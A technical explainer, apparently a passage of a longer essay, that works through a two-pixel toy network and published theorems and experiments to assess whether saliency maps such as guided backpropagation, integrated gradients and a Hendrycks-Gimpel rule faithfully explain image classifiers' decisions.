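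All three of its hidden units are on for the image (1, 2), so only the signs and sizes of the backward signals matter. For class A, the three units receive signals of 0.1, 2 and −1. Guided backpropagation removes the −1 and keeps the other two:

0.1 × (3, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (−1.7, 2.1)

The Hendrycks-Gimpel rule also removes the −1, but replaces both of the others with 1:

1 × (3, 1) + 1 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

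For class B the signals are 2, 0.1 and −1. The first two have swapped sizes, but their signs are unchanged.

| Rule | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | (−2.7, 2.1) | (4.9, 2.1) |
| Deconvolutional network | (−1.7, 2.1) | (5.9, 2.1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (−1.7, 2.1) | (5.9, 2.1) |
| Hendrycks-Gimpel map | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation agree here because every unit is on. They would differ if one were off.

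The Hendrycks-Gimpel map gives the first pixel a score of 2 for class A, which implies that brightening the pixel raises the logit. But brightening it by 0.1 lowers the logit from 1.5 to 1.23. The map's sign is correct in the other three cases.

The error comes from treating the first two units as equally important. Brightening the first pixel raises the first unit's output and lowers the second's. For class A, the second unit has 20 times the weight of the first, so the loss outweighs the gain. With both signals set to 1, the gain looks larger because the first unit responds three times as strongly to the pixel. The smooth rule produces a smaller error of the same kind. It gives class A's first pixel a score of 0.47, which is still positive, when used in this network's backward pass without the extra division.

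Guided backpropagation gets all four signs right in this example, but it isn't guaranteed to, because it discards the units that count against a class. If the third unit's weight for class B were −7 instead of −1, the true derivative for the first pixel would be −1.1, but guided backpropagation would still give 5.9.

In this network, the Hendrycks-Gimpel map is the gradient of the total output of the units that support the class, with each unit counted equally. The first two units support the class, and their outputs add up to 6. Brightening either pixel by 0.1 raises this total to 6.2, which matches the scores of 2. In VGG-16, the corresponding total runs over first-layer units, which detect simple features such as small edges and patches of colour, and the later layers select which units to include. The map of the desert therefore shows how to make the selected detectors respond more strongly.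 That could also raise the "lakeside" logit, and perhaps often does, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

The two-pixel example also raises a problem of class sensitivity. The two classes have quite different gradients but get identical maps because the same units support both. Two classes in a real network are unlikely to match so perfectly. The last hidden layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units, and two classes are guaranteed the same map only if the signal has the same sign for both at every active unit. Classes that rely on many of the same units could still get similar maps, even if one depends on those units far more heavily.

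A toy network with hand-picked weights can show that the map sometimes gets the direction wrong, but not how often this happens in VGG-16. For small changes, we could measure how often by comparing the signs of the map with those of the true gradient over many photographs. Each comparison would need only one extra backward pass. Painting white clouds blue is a large change, so the true gradient may also get the direction wrong. The direct test is to recolour the clouds and run the network again, but Hendrycks and Gimpel don't describe such an experiment.

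### What tests of related methods can tell us

No published study appears to have tested whether this map is faithful, for example by scrambling the network or deleting pixels. The closest evidence concerns guided backpropagation. Gu and Tresp used it to explain why networks misclassify adversarial images, which people sometimes assume was the purpose of the Hendrycks-Gimpel map. They accepted that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image, but their numerical analysis showed that its maps also contain information that distinguishes one class from another. They then proposed an enhanced version that makes more use of this information.

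The Hendrycks-Gimpel map may not contain the class information that Gu and Tresp found in guided backpropagation maps. In the two-pixel network, guided backpropagation gives the two classes different maps only because it keeps the sizes of the signals, which the Hendrycks-Gimpel rule discards. If the information Gu and Tresp found also depends on signal sizes, the Hendrycks-Gimpel map could lose much of it. Evidence against guided backpropagation applies more readily to the Hendrycks-Gimpel map where the fault lies in removing negative signals, because both rules remove them.

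Guided backpropagation is still in use. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists relatively high-resolution heatmaps among the method's main strengths. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to a network for detecting a heart-rhythm disorder in electrical recordings of the heart. The paper gives every point in the recording a relevance score and describes the method as focusing on features that positively influence the network's activation, the same reasoning that Springenberg and colleagues gave in 2014. Hendrycks had become a critic of saliency maps by 2025.

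## What can be proved about maps that alter the backward pass

The gradient depends only on the function that a network computes, but a map with a modified backward rule can also depend on how the network is built. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a method "implementation invariant" if it gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. A small change to the two-pixel network shows that the Hendrycks-Gimpel map lacks this property. The network's first hidden unit affects class A with a weight of 0.1. If we replace that unit with two identical copies, each with a weight of 0.05, the logit and the gradient stay the same for every image. But the Hendrycks-Gimpel map changes from (2, 2) to (5, 3), because it counts each copy in full.

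Guided backpropagation gives the same map after this change, because the two halves of the signal add up to the whole. Its map does change if the copies have weights of 1.1 and −1, which also add up to 0.1. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 and keeps the 1.1, so the map goes from (−1.7, 2.1) to (1.3, 3.1), and the first pixel's sign flips.

Exact copies like these are unlikely in a trained network, so we can't infer from the example what the maps usually show. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in networks with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

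### Why guided backpropagation returns the image

Their network has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the logits. They count the input as a layer too, and so call it a three-layer network. Each filter has p numbers and meets every patch of the image. If wᵢ is filter i and yⱼ is patch j, the logit of class k is

Sₖ = Σ V(i, j, k) × ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ), summed over all filters i and patches j

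Here V(i, j, k) is the weight that connects a hidden unit to the class. All the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The network has learned nothing, so a recognisable cat in one of its maps cannot come from training.

The backward pass crosses only one ReLU in this network, which makes the map easy to write down. For each patch, it is a sum of filters multiplied by class weights, placed where the patch was. The rules differ only in which terms they keep:

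| Rule | Class weights it keeps | Filters it keeps | Average of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | All | Those whose unit is on | Zero |
| Deconvolutional network | Positive ones | All | Zero |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive ones | Those whose unit is on | A copy of the patch |

A unit is on when its filter has a positive dot product with the patch, so all the filters that remain point to the patch's side. At right angles to the patch, they are as likely to point one way as the other, and these parts cancel out. What is left points along the patch. Counting filters whose unit is off as zero, the average is

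c/√(2π) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

where ‖yⱼ‖ is the patch's length as a vector. After guided backpropagation has replaced the negative class weights with zero, the class weights average c/√(2π) as well. The filters and class weights are independent, so the average contribution of a filter is the product, c²/(2π) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖. With enough filters the sum settles close to this average, and the patches together form the image. The class k has dropped out of the formula.

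The copy is inexact because the formula divides each patch by its length, which makes faint patches stand out more than they do in the photograph. Nie and colleagues obtain the image itself by assuming that all patches have the same length.

The true gradient also keeps the negative class weights, which cancel the positive ones on average, so only random noise remains. The gradient is still correct, because a random network's sensitivity to its pixels is random. The deconvolutional network gives noise because it also includes filters whose units are off, and the average of all the filters is zero.

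The number of filters needed depends on the size of a filter, not the size of the image. Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below ε takes at most about p/ε² filters, ignoring smaller factors, where p is the number of values in a filter. For filters three pixels square with three colour channels, p is 27, and an error of 0.1 takes on the order of a thousand filters. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit covers the whole image, so p is the number of values in the image.

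They checked this on a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even when they shrank the photograph to 64 pixels square, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did not produce as good a picture as a convolutional network with 64 filters.

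### Pooling, depth and trained weights

Max-pooling makes the deconvolutional network behave much like guided backpropagation. It sends the backward signal only to the largest value in each neighbourhood, and because values after a ReLU are never negative, that value usually belongs to a unit that is on. Pooling therefore roughly restores the condition that the deconvolutional rule leaves out, which is that the signal passes only through units that are on. However, pooling also drops units that are on but not the largest in their neighbourhood, and it picks a unit that is off when the whole neighbourhood is off. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like patterns in deconvolutional maps. When they added max-pooling to their random network, its deconvolutional map changed from noise to a recognisable cat.

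Adding more layers changes little, because the signal that reaches the first layer of a deep random network is also a sum of many random weights. It is therefore approximately normal with mean zero, like the class weights in the small network. A VGG-16 with random weights reproduced the fine detail of the photograph under both guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional rule.

Nie and colleagues give a less rigorous argument for trained networks. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and disappears from the map. Later layers remove more patches. The map would then be a partial copy of the image, with some of the background removed.

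The other part concerns class sensitivity. They plotted histograms of the weights of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, and the two were almost identical. They infer that a backward signal from any unit in that layer produces nearly the same picture, so it hardly matters which units a class relies on. This is the weakest step in the paper, because two units can have identical histograms and still attach their weights to completely different inputs.

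Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are better evidence. When they computed maps of the tabby photograph for other classes, the gradient map changed greatly, while the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network hardly changed. They then computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between an image's two maps was much larger for the gradient method than for the other two.

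That result shows that the gradient map changes with the class, but not that it marks the right pixels. The distance between maps was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the gradient map is noise and two maps differ only because the noise differs.

Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the other two stayed almost the same. In another experiment, they loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more background from the guided backpropagation map, but loading the trained fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. The map therefore reflects what the convolutional layers filter out, but very little of how the fully connected layers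 choose a class.

Gu and Tresp dispute part of this conclusion. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs containing several labelled objects and made guided backpropagation maps for pairs of classes in the same photograph. The two maps in each pair had zeros at almost exactly the same pixels, as the critics would expect, but the average size of their scores differed by 0 to 80%. Researchers usually rescale each map before displaying it, which hides this difference.

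This makes it more likely that the Hendrycks-Gimpel map loses the class information, but doesn't prove it, because Gu and Tresp compared zeros among the pixels, not among hidden units.

### Extending the proof to the Hendrycks-Gimpel map

Nie and colleagues did not analyse the Hendrycks-Gimpel rule. The extension below is an original, unpublished derivation, but it requires only one change to their proof.

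In the small random network, the signal that reaches each hidden unit is the class weight. Hendrycks and Gimpel replace it with 1 if it is positive and the unit is on. A class weight with mean zero is positive half the time, so the average contribution of a filter to the map is

½ × c/√(2π) × yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

This again points along the patch and doesn't depend on the class. With enough filters, the Hendrycks-Gimpel map also recovers the image and boosts faint patches in the same way.

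It should do so with fewer filters. Both maps are sums of filters with random multipliers, and the more uneven the multipliers, the noisier the sum. We can measure the unevenness by dividing the average squared multiplier by the square of the average multiplier:

| Rule | Average squared multiplier | Square of the average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | c²/2 | c²/(2π) | π |
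| Hendrycks-Gimpel map | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |

If ρ is this ratio and N is the number of filters, the squared error of the copy of a patch, relative to the squared length of the average, is (πpρ − 1)/N. The number of filters needed for a given accuracy is almost proportional to ρ, so the Hendrycks-Gimpel map needs about 2/π, or 64%, as many as guided backpropagation. For patches of 27 numbers (p = 27), a relative error of a quarter, or a squared error of 1/16, takes about 2,700 filters with the Hendrycks-Gimpel map and 4,250 with guided backpropagation. A recognisable picture takes far fewer, because neighbouring patches overlap and some of the noise averages out.

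This suggests that the map in Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure may show more of the photograph's detail simply because it is a less noisy copy of the photograph.

The result extends to deep random networks under the same approximations. It requires only that the signal reaching the first layer is positive about half the time, whatever the filters are. This should hold with the Hendrycks-Gimpel rule, because the signal is still a sum of many random weights with mean zero.

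None of this covers trained networks, whose filters are neither random nor independent of the layers above them. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a decoder could reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output in nine ImageNet networks, and found that the difference between trained and random layers varied by architecture. They did not study saliency maps, but given this variation, a proof that the image gets through random layers may fit some trained networks much better than others.

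To settle the matter for VGG-16, one would compute Hendrycks-Gimpel maps for several classes on the same photographs and compare how much they change from class to class with how much guided backpropagation maps change.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Other methods lose information about the class being explained, for a reason unrelated to random weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied rules that pass back a quantity called relevance instead of a gradient. Under the z⁺ rule, each unit divides its relevance among the inputs that raised its value, in proportion to how much each contributed, and ignores the inputs that lowered it. Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all use this rule.

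Passing relevance back through a layer then means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector. The proof excludes a few special cases, such as matrices that approach a limit with a column of zeros or two columns at right angles.

A two-by-two matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) illustrates how quickly this can happen. Relevance that starts entirely at the first unit picks out the first column, and relevance that starts at the second picks out the second. Repeated multiplication gives:

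| Layers | Starting at the first unit | Starting at the second unit | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 36.9° |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 12.7° |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 4.2° |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 1.4° |

Every later vector is a mixture of the earlier columns with no negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of possible directions keeps shrinking. After four layers, the result is almost the same wherever the relevance started. In a classifier, the relevance starts at the class being explained, so the result is almost the same whichever class the map supposedly explains.

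The theorem concerns an infinite product, but real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with random matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the columns of non-negative matrices became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because relevance passes only between neighbouring positions.

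The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network or the Hendrycks-Gimpel rule. Their matrices contain negative weights, and they set negative signals to zero at each ReLU, so the backward pass is no longer a plain matrix product. For guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network, the evidence comes from experiments.

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. In one test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z⁺ version of LRP produced almost indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The methods fell into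 the same two groups when the researchers randomised the network's weights from the last layer down.

They also replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both back towards the input, and measured the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, so the layers above the chosen one can affect only the map's overall scale and sign. They report values of at least 0.99 for every method they examined except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to gradient times input. LRP with unusually heavy negative weights converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were also noisier.

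The methods that failed Sixt and colleagues' tests include deep Taylor decomposition, the usual versions of LRP, excitation backpropagation, PatternAttribution, the deconvolutional network, guided backpropagation and RectGrad. The exception, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's value with its value on a reference image. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at every layer. When the team removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that negative contributions are what preserve information about the class.

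Some proposed repairs only hide the problem. One uses a non-converging rule in the fully connected layers and LRP's usual rule in the convolutional layers. Scrambling VGG-16's weights changed the resulting maps, but mainly in the brightness of each region, while the details within a region stayed the same. Another repair subtracts the map for the competing classes from the map for the class being explained. The difference is more sensitive to the class, but the two maps are still nearly identical.

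*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* introduced RectGrad as a stricter form of guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back only if the signal multiplied by the unit's output exceeds a threshold. The paper argues that Nie and colleagues' proof does not apply to RectGrad, because this product is not normally distributed and the threshold varies from layer to layer. In its tests on the Inception V4 network, RectGrad maps often changed when an adversarial image changed the prediction. But Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad failed on their networks with the recommended threshold, so it can have the fault that the proof describes even if the proof's assumptions do not hold for it.

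### The input-alignment reply

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that these maps resemble the image but argue that the maps show which information from the image the network used in its decision. In their view, critics misread the maps as importance scores.

Their theory covers what they call negative filtering rules. Such a rule sets some terms of the ordinary backward pass to zero, which increases the dot product between the backward signal and the activations of the layer it reaches. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule are all negative filtering rules. They measure a map's alignment with the image by the cosine of the angle between the two.

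One theorem generalises the result of Nie and colleagues. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any negative filtering rule approximately returns the image if the weights have mean zero and favour no direction, even if they are not normally distributed. The theorem covers RectGrad, so it weakens the earlier claim that RectGrad does more than recover the image.

A further theorem, for deeper networks, assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles. Under this assumption, a backward signal that exactly matches the hidden activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the image as a random signal would. Zheng and colleagues infer that improving alignment in the upper layers improves it further down. This inference also needs experiments, because the theorem compares only a perfect match with a random signal. When they applied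 the modified rules to more and more layers of VGG-16, starting from the top, alignment rose. The increase was smaller in the trained network, whose weight vectors are further from equal length and from right angles.

The Hendrycks-Gimpel rule falls strictly outside their class, because it rescales the signals it keeps as well as removing others. The z⁺ rule also rescales signals, but Zheng and colleagues disregard this, arguing that software rescales the finished map anyway. That argument works for a factor shared by the whole layer, but both rules multiply each unit's signal by a different factor.

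Their measure still applies to the map, whatever its rule. For the two-pixel network and the image (1, 2), the alignments are:

| Rule | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Hendrycks-Gimpel map | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The Hendrycks-Gimpel map is by far the closest to the image for both classes, but it is also the only one with the wrong sign for class A's first pixel. A map can evidently become more like the image while becoming a worse guide to the logit. For class B, guided backpropagation raises the dot product with the image from 9.1 to 10.1 but lowers the alignment, so a rule can meet the condition in the definition without bringing the map closer to the image.

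Zheng and colleagues also challenge the claim that later layers have no influence. They removed most of the later weights of VGG-16 instead of randomising them, keeping, for instance, only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, which shows that changes to the later layers can affect them. But randomising the weights destroys everything those layers have learned and still leaves the maps largely intact. The maps seem to depend on having many connections in the later layers, but hardly on what those connections encode.

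In another experiment, they started the backward pass from only the 10% of units with the largest activations in a layer, and then from only the 10% with the smallest activations above zero. In the higher layers, the two maps were practically the same. Zheng and colleagues use this result to reject the rival theory that attributes the maps' stability to a few large activations. It also means that a user cannot tell from the map which of those high-level units mattered.

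Their account supports only the claim that a trained network's map shows roughly which parts of the image got through its convolutional filters. Nie and colleagues had already said much the same when they described the maps as partial image recovery. Information can get through the filters without affecting the decision, so the account does not establish that the maps are faithful in the sense of identifying what the network used to choose this class over another.

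To connect the maps with the network's decisions, Zheng and colleagues fed the maps back into the network as images. They used guided backpropagation on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They scored each map by comparing the last layer's evidence for the predicted class with the evidence from the original photograph, with 1 meaning no change. The scores formed two clusters, and the network was right more often about the photographs in the higher one. A low score may be a useful warning of an error, but the score is a poor test of whether a map is faithful. A map can score well just by closely resembling the photograph, which would itself score exactly 1.

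Zheng and colleagues also trained networks with backdoors, which make a network predict a chosen class whenever a trigger appears in the image. The attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and they report that the maps highlighted all four kinds of trigger they tried. This is their strongest evidence, because the experimenter knows that the trigger caused the prediction. But some triggers are conspicuous patches, which would show up in any map that copies the image. Mapping the same altered photographs with a network that has no backdoor would show whether the triggers stand out even when they don't cause the prediction.

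## What can be proved about the plain gradient

The plain gradient is the true derivative of the logit, so it exactly gives the effect of a small enough pixel change. In the two-pixel network, the gradient's predictions were correct only until a ReLU switched off.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a user can correctly determine from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to small changes in one pixel, if the changes are small enough. No single distance is small enough for every network, because a ReLU may switch arbitrarily close to the image.

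### Saturation and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input function to show what the gradient can miss:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which is correct for small changes. But lowering x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zero gradient that the input played no part. This is an example of saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a smoother example, 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output there is 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the derivative is only 0.034. Gradient times input doesn't help, since it is also 0.034.

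Redundant evidence can have the same effect. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and both pixels are 1, either pixel alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and the output falls only if both pixels get darker. Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy. As *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out, a bicycle is still recognisable with any single pixel missing, but much less so with a whole wheel missing.

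Integrated gradients gives nonzero scores in both examples. In the first, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in output. In the second, the two redundant pixels get 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues require that when an image and its baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this requirement, while integrated gradients meets it because its scores add up to the change in output.

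However, the user now has to choose a baseline. If it is 1 instead of 0 in the first example, integrated gradients also gives zero, because the output is the same at both ends of the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows the same dependence for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the second input a score of 1 and the first a score of 0. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in output from different baselines.

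*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* treats the baseline as a setting that defines what counts as a missing feature. One response is to average over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. This makes the scores depend less on any one image, but someone still has to choose which images to average. *FRInGe* (2026) surveys such methods and proposes choosing the reference point among the network's possible predictions instead of among images.

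Integrated gradients can also miss a feature that would matter after a larger change to the input. In an example from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a ReLU receives −2 and so outputs zero. If the ReLU stays off along the whole path from the baseline, the gradient and integrated gradients are both zero, although a large enough change would switch it on. Zero is still correct as a measure of contribution, since the ReLU added nothing to this output.

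### What the softmax cancels

The gradient map explains a logit, but the network's prediction depends only on how the logits compare. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how much this matters. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit:

S̃ₖ(x) = Sₖ(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g of the image to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by e^g. This factor cancels, so every probability stays the same. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Two networks can therefore assign the same probabilities to every image and have completely different gradient maps.

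In the two-pixel network, the second pixel has no local bearing on the choice between the classes. Adding a multiple of that pixel to both logits can erase it from the maps or make it dominate them:

| Added to both logits | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient of B − A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2.7, 2.1) | (4.9, 2.1) | (7.6, 0) | 99.95% |
| −2.1x₂ | (−2.7, 0) | (4.9, 0) | (7.6, 0) | 99.95% |
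| 50x₂ | (−2.7, 52.1) | (4.9, 52.1) | (7.6, 0) | 99.95% |

The usual training loss cannot tell these three networks apart, because it depends only on the probabilities.

Srinivas and Fleuret's conclusion that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own" is too strong for someone who wants to know about the logit itself, since the gradient is still that logit's exact derivative. But most users want to know why the network chose a class, which a single logit's gradient does not show on its own.

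Logit gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If we treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability density over images, the logit's gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class under this model. Gradient maps would look sensible when the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

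To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary network. The second had an extra training objective that moved its implicit model closer to the real images, and the third had one that moved it further away. The fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked lowest and measured how well the network still classified the images. The second and fourth networks did best and the third did worst, as expected from the hypothesis.

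The researchers also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace in images for the ordinary network, because some networks might tolerate missing pixels better than others. Maps from the second and fourth networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. A faithful map should describe the network it came from, so this suggests that a map can do well on the test by showing where objects usually are.

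The explanation remains a conjecture. The gradient penalty worked about as well as the objective designed to improve the implicit model, so smoother gradients may be the cause. The ordinary network's implicit model also fit the data poorly, assigning higher probability to noisy images than to real ones. If the conjecture is right, a gradient map may partly show what is typical of a class. It could then have feature leakage, marking places where the deciding feature appears only in other images. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend either avoiding logit gradients or using them only with networks trained like the second or fourth. The second network's accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary one.

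### Explaining the difference between two logits

A simple remedy is to take the gradient of the difference between two logits, since anything added to both cancels out. In the two-pixel network, the gradient of B's logit minus A's is (7.6, 0) in every row of the table. This correctly shows that only the first pixel affects the choice between A and B, and that brightening that pixel favours B.

The gradient of a class's log-probability also cancels g. A formula in Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix implies that it is a weighted average of such differences, where pⱼ is the probability of class j:

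∇ log p_c = Σⱼ pⱼ × (∇S_c − ∇Sⱼ)

For class B this gives only (0.0038, 0), because the weight on class A is its probability of 0.05%. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when a network is this confident, small amounts of noise can easily overwhelm the gradient of the loss. The plain difference of logits doesn't shrink this way.

With a thousand classes, the user has to choose a rival class, and the map depends on that choice. The runner-up is a natural one. But if a network classifies a photograph as a cat and ranks dog second, fur that supports both equally will vanish from the map. That is correct for the question "why a cat rather than a dog?" but misleading for "why an animal rather than a boat?" Subtracting the average of all the logits also cancels g, without the need to choose a rival, but it gives hundreds of classes with almost no predicted probability the same weight as the plausible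 ones.

The difference of logits can still saturate, and it has another problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate for the gradient of the loss. They add a rapid, shallow ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss, which changes its value by at most ε but its derivative by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivative by up to 10. A ripple in one logit would do the same to a difference of logits. Two networks that behave almost identically can therefore have very different gradients, whichever output we explain. Trained networks may not contain such extreme ripples, but the definition of the gradient doesn't rule them out.

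### Completeness against local importance

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret set out two reasonable requirements that conflict. Both concern piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks:

- **Weak dependence.** Within one linear piece, the map depends only on that piece's weights and constant, and not on where in the piece the image lies.
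- **Completeness.** Anyone who has the map and the image can recover the output, or its difference from the output at a baseline.

A map generally cannot meet both requirements, because it has one number too few. This counting argument assumes the map doesn't use tricks such as interleaving the digits of two numbers in one score.

The gradient satisfies weak dependence but fails completeness, so a change to the network can alter its prediction without altering the gradient. In the two-pixel network, adding 10 to class A's logit raises it from 1.5 to 11.5, above class B's 9.1. The prediction for this image changes from B to A, but neither class's gradient changes. The gradient of the difference between the logits doesn't change either, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

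Srinivas and Fleuret put guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network on the gradient's side of the divide. The Hendrycks-Gimpel map belongs there too, since it stays the same until a ReLU or a max-pooling choice switches. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition are on the other side. They are complete, but their scores can change within a single linear piece. The following network is a continuous version of Srinivas and Fleuret's example:

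S = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1)

When both pixels are above 1, this simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂. With a black baseline, the scores are:

| Image | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

The first two integrated-gradients results are exactly right as measures of contribution. The pixels don't interact in this version, so each score is the sum of that pixel's own terms, and at (1.5, 1.5) the second pixel adds more than the first. Srinivas and Fleuret find these results counterintuitive because the output is always more sensitive to the first pixel.

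Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the theorem by scoring the network's constants (biases) as well as its pixels. In a ReLU network, each pixel times its derivative, plus each bias times its derivative, adds up exactly to the output. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, this "full gradient" credits the entire output to the leading constant 1 and nothing to x. It needs no baseline, but it doesn't show that the output would fall to 0 if x did. To produce an image, they combine the pixel and bias terms into one map called FullGrad. They describe this map as approximate, and the theorem still applies to any single map.

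### What complete scores cannot show

Completeness can hide how the network would respond to a change. Consider two networks with a single pixel, whose value is 1:

f(x) = x

h(x) = 4x − 6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

f and h both output 0 for a black baseline and 1 for the image, so a complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in both. But brightening the pixel raises f and lowers h. The gradient distinguishes the two functions because it is 1 for f and −2 for h.

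Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear. They use the stricter sense of completeness, in which the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

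The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then, for any two local behaviours, one network can have the first and another the second while both give the feature the same score. In the worst case, a user who relies on the score can do no better than guess whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all.

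The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation or the Hendrycks-Gimpel map, because none of them is complete. They can still be unfaithful for other reasons. For example, the Hendrycks-Gimpel map gets the sign wrong in the two-pixel network. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result about what users can infer from scores that are complete and linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem more broadly, as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a kind of faithfulness, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

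Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear scores can have the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time, even for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. They also tested trained networks, where scores could be more reliable than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained images. They then changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was unusually large. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but it was also close to guessing on images.

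That last result is surprising, given the gradient's guarantee for small changes. The results were similar with changes of only 1%, and with even smaller ones the output often didn't change because of the computer's limited precision. A single pixel's effect may have been too small to measure reliably, or ReLUs may have switched on or off even within these small ranges. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were closer to linear.

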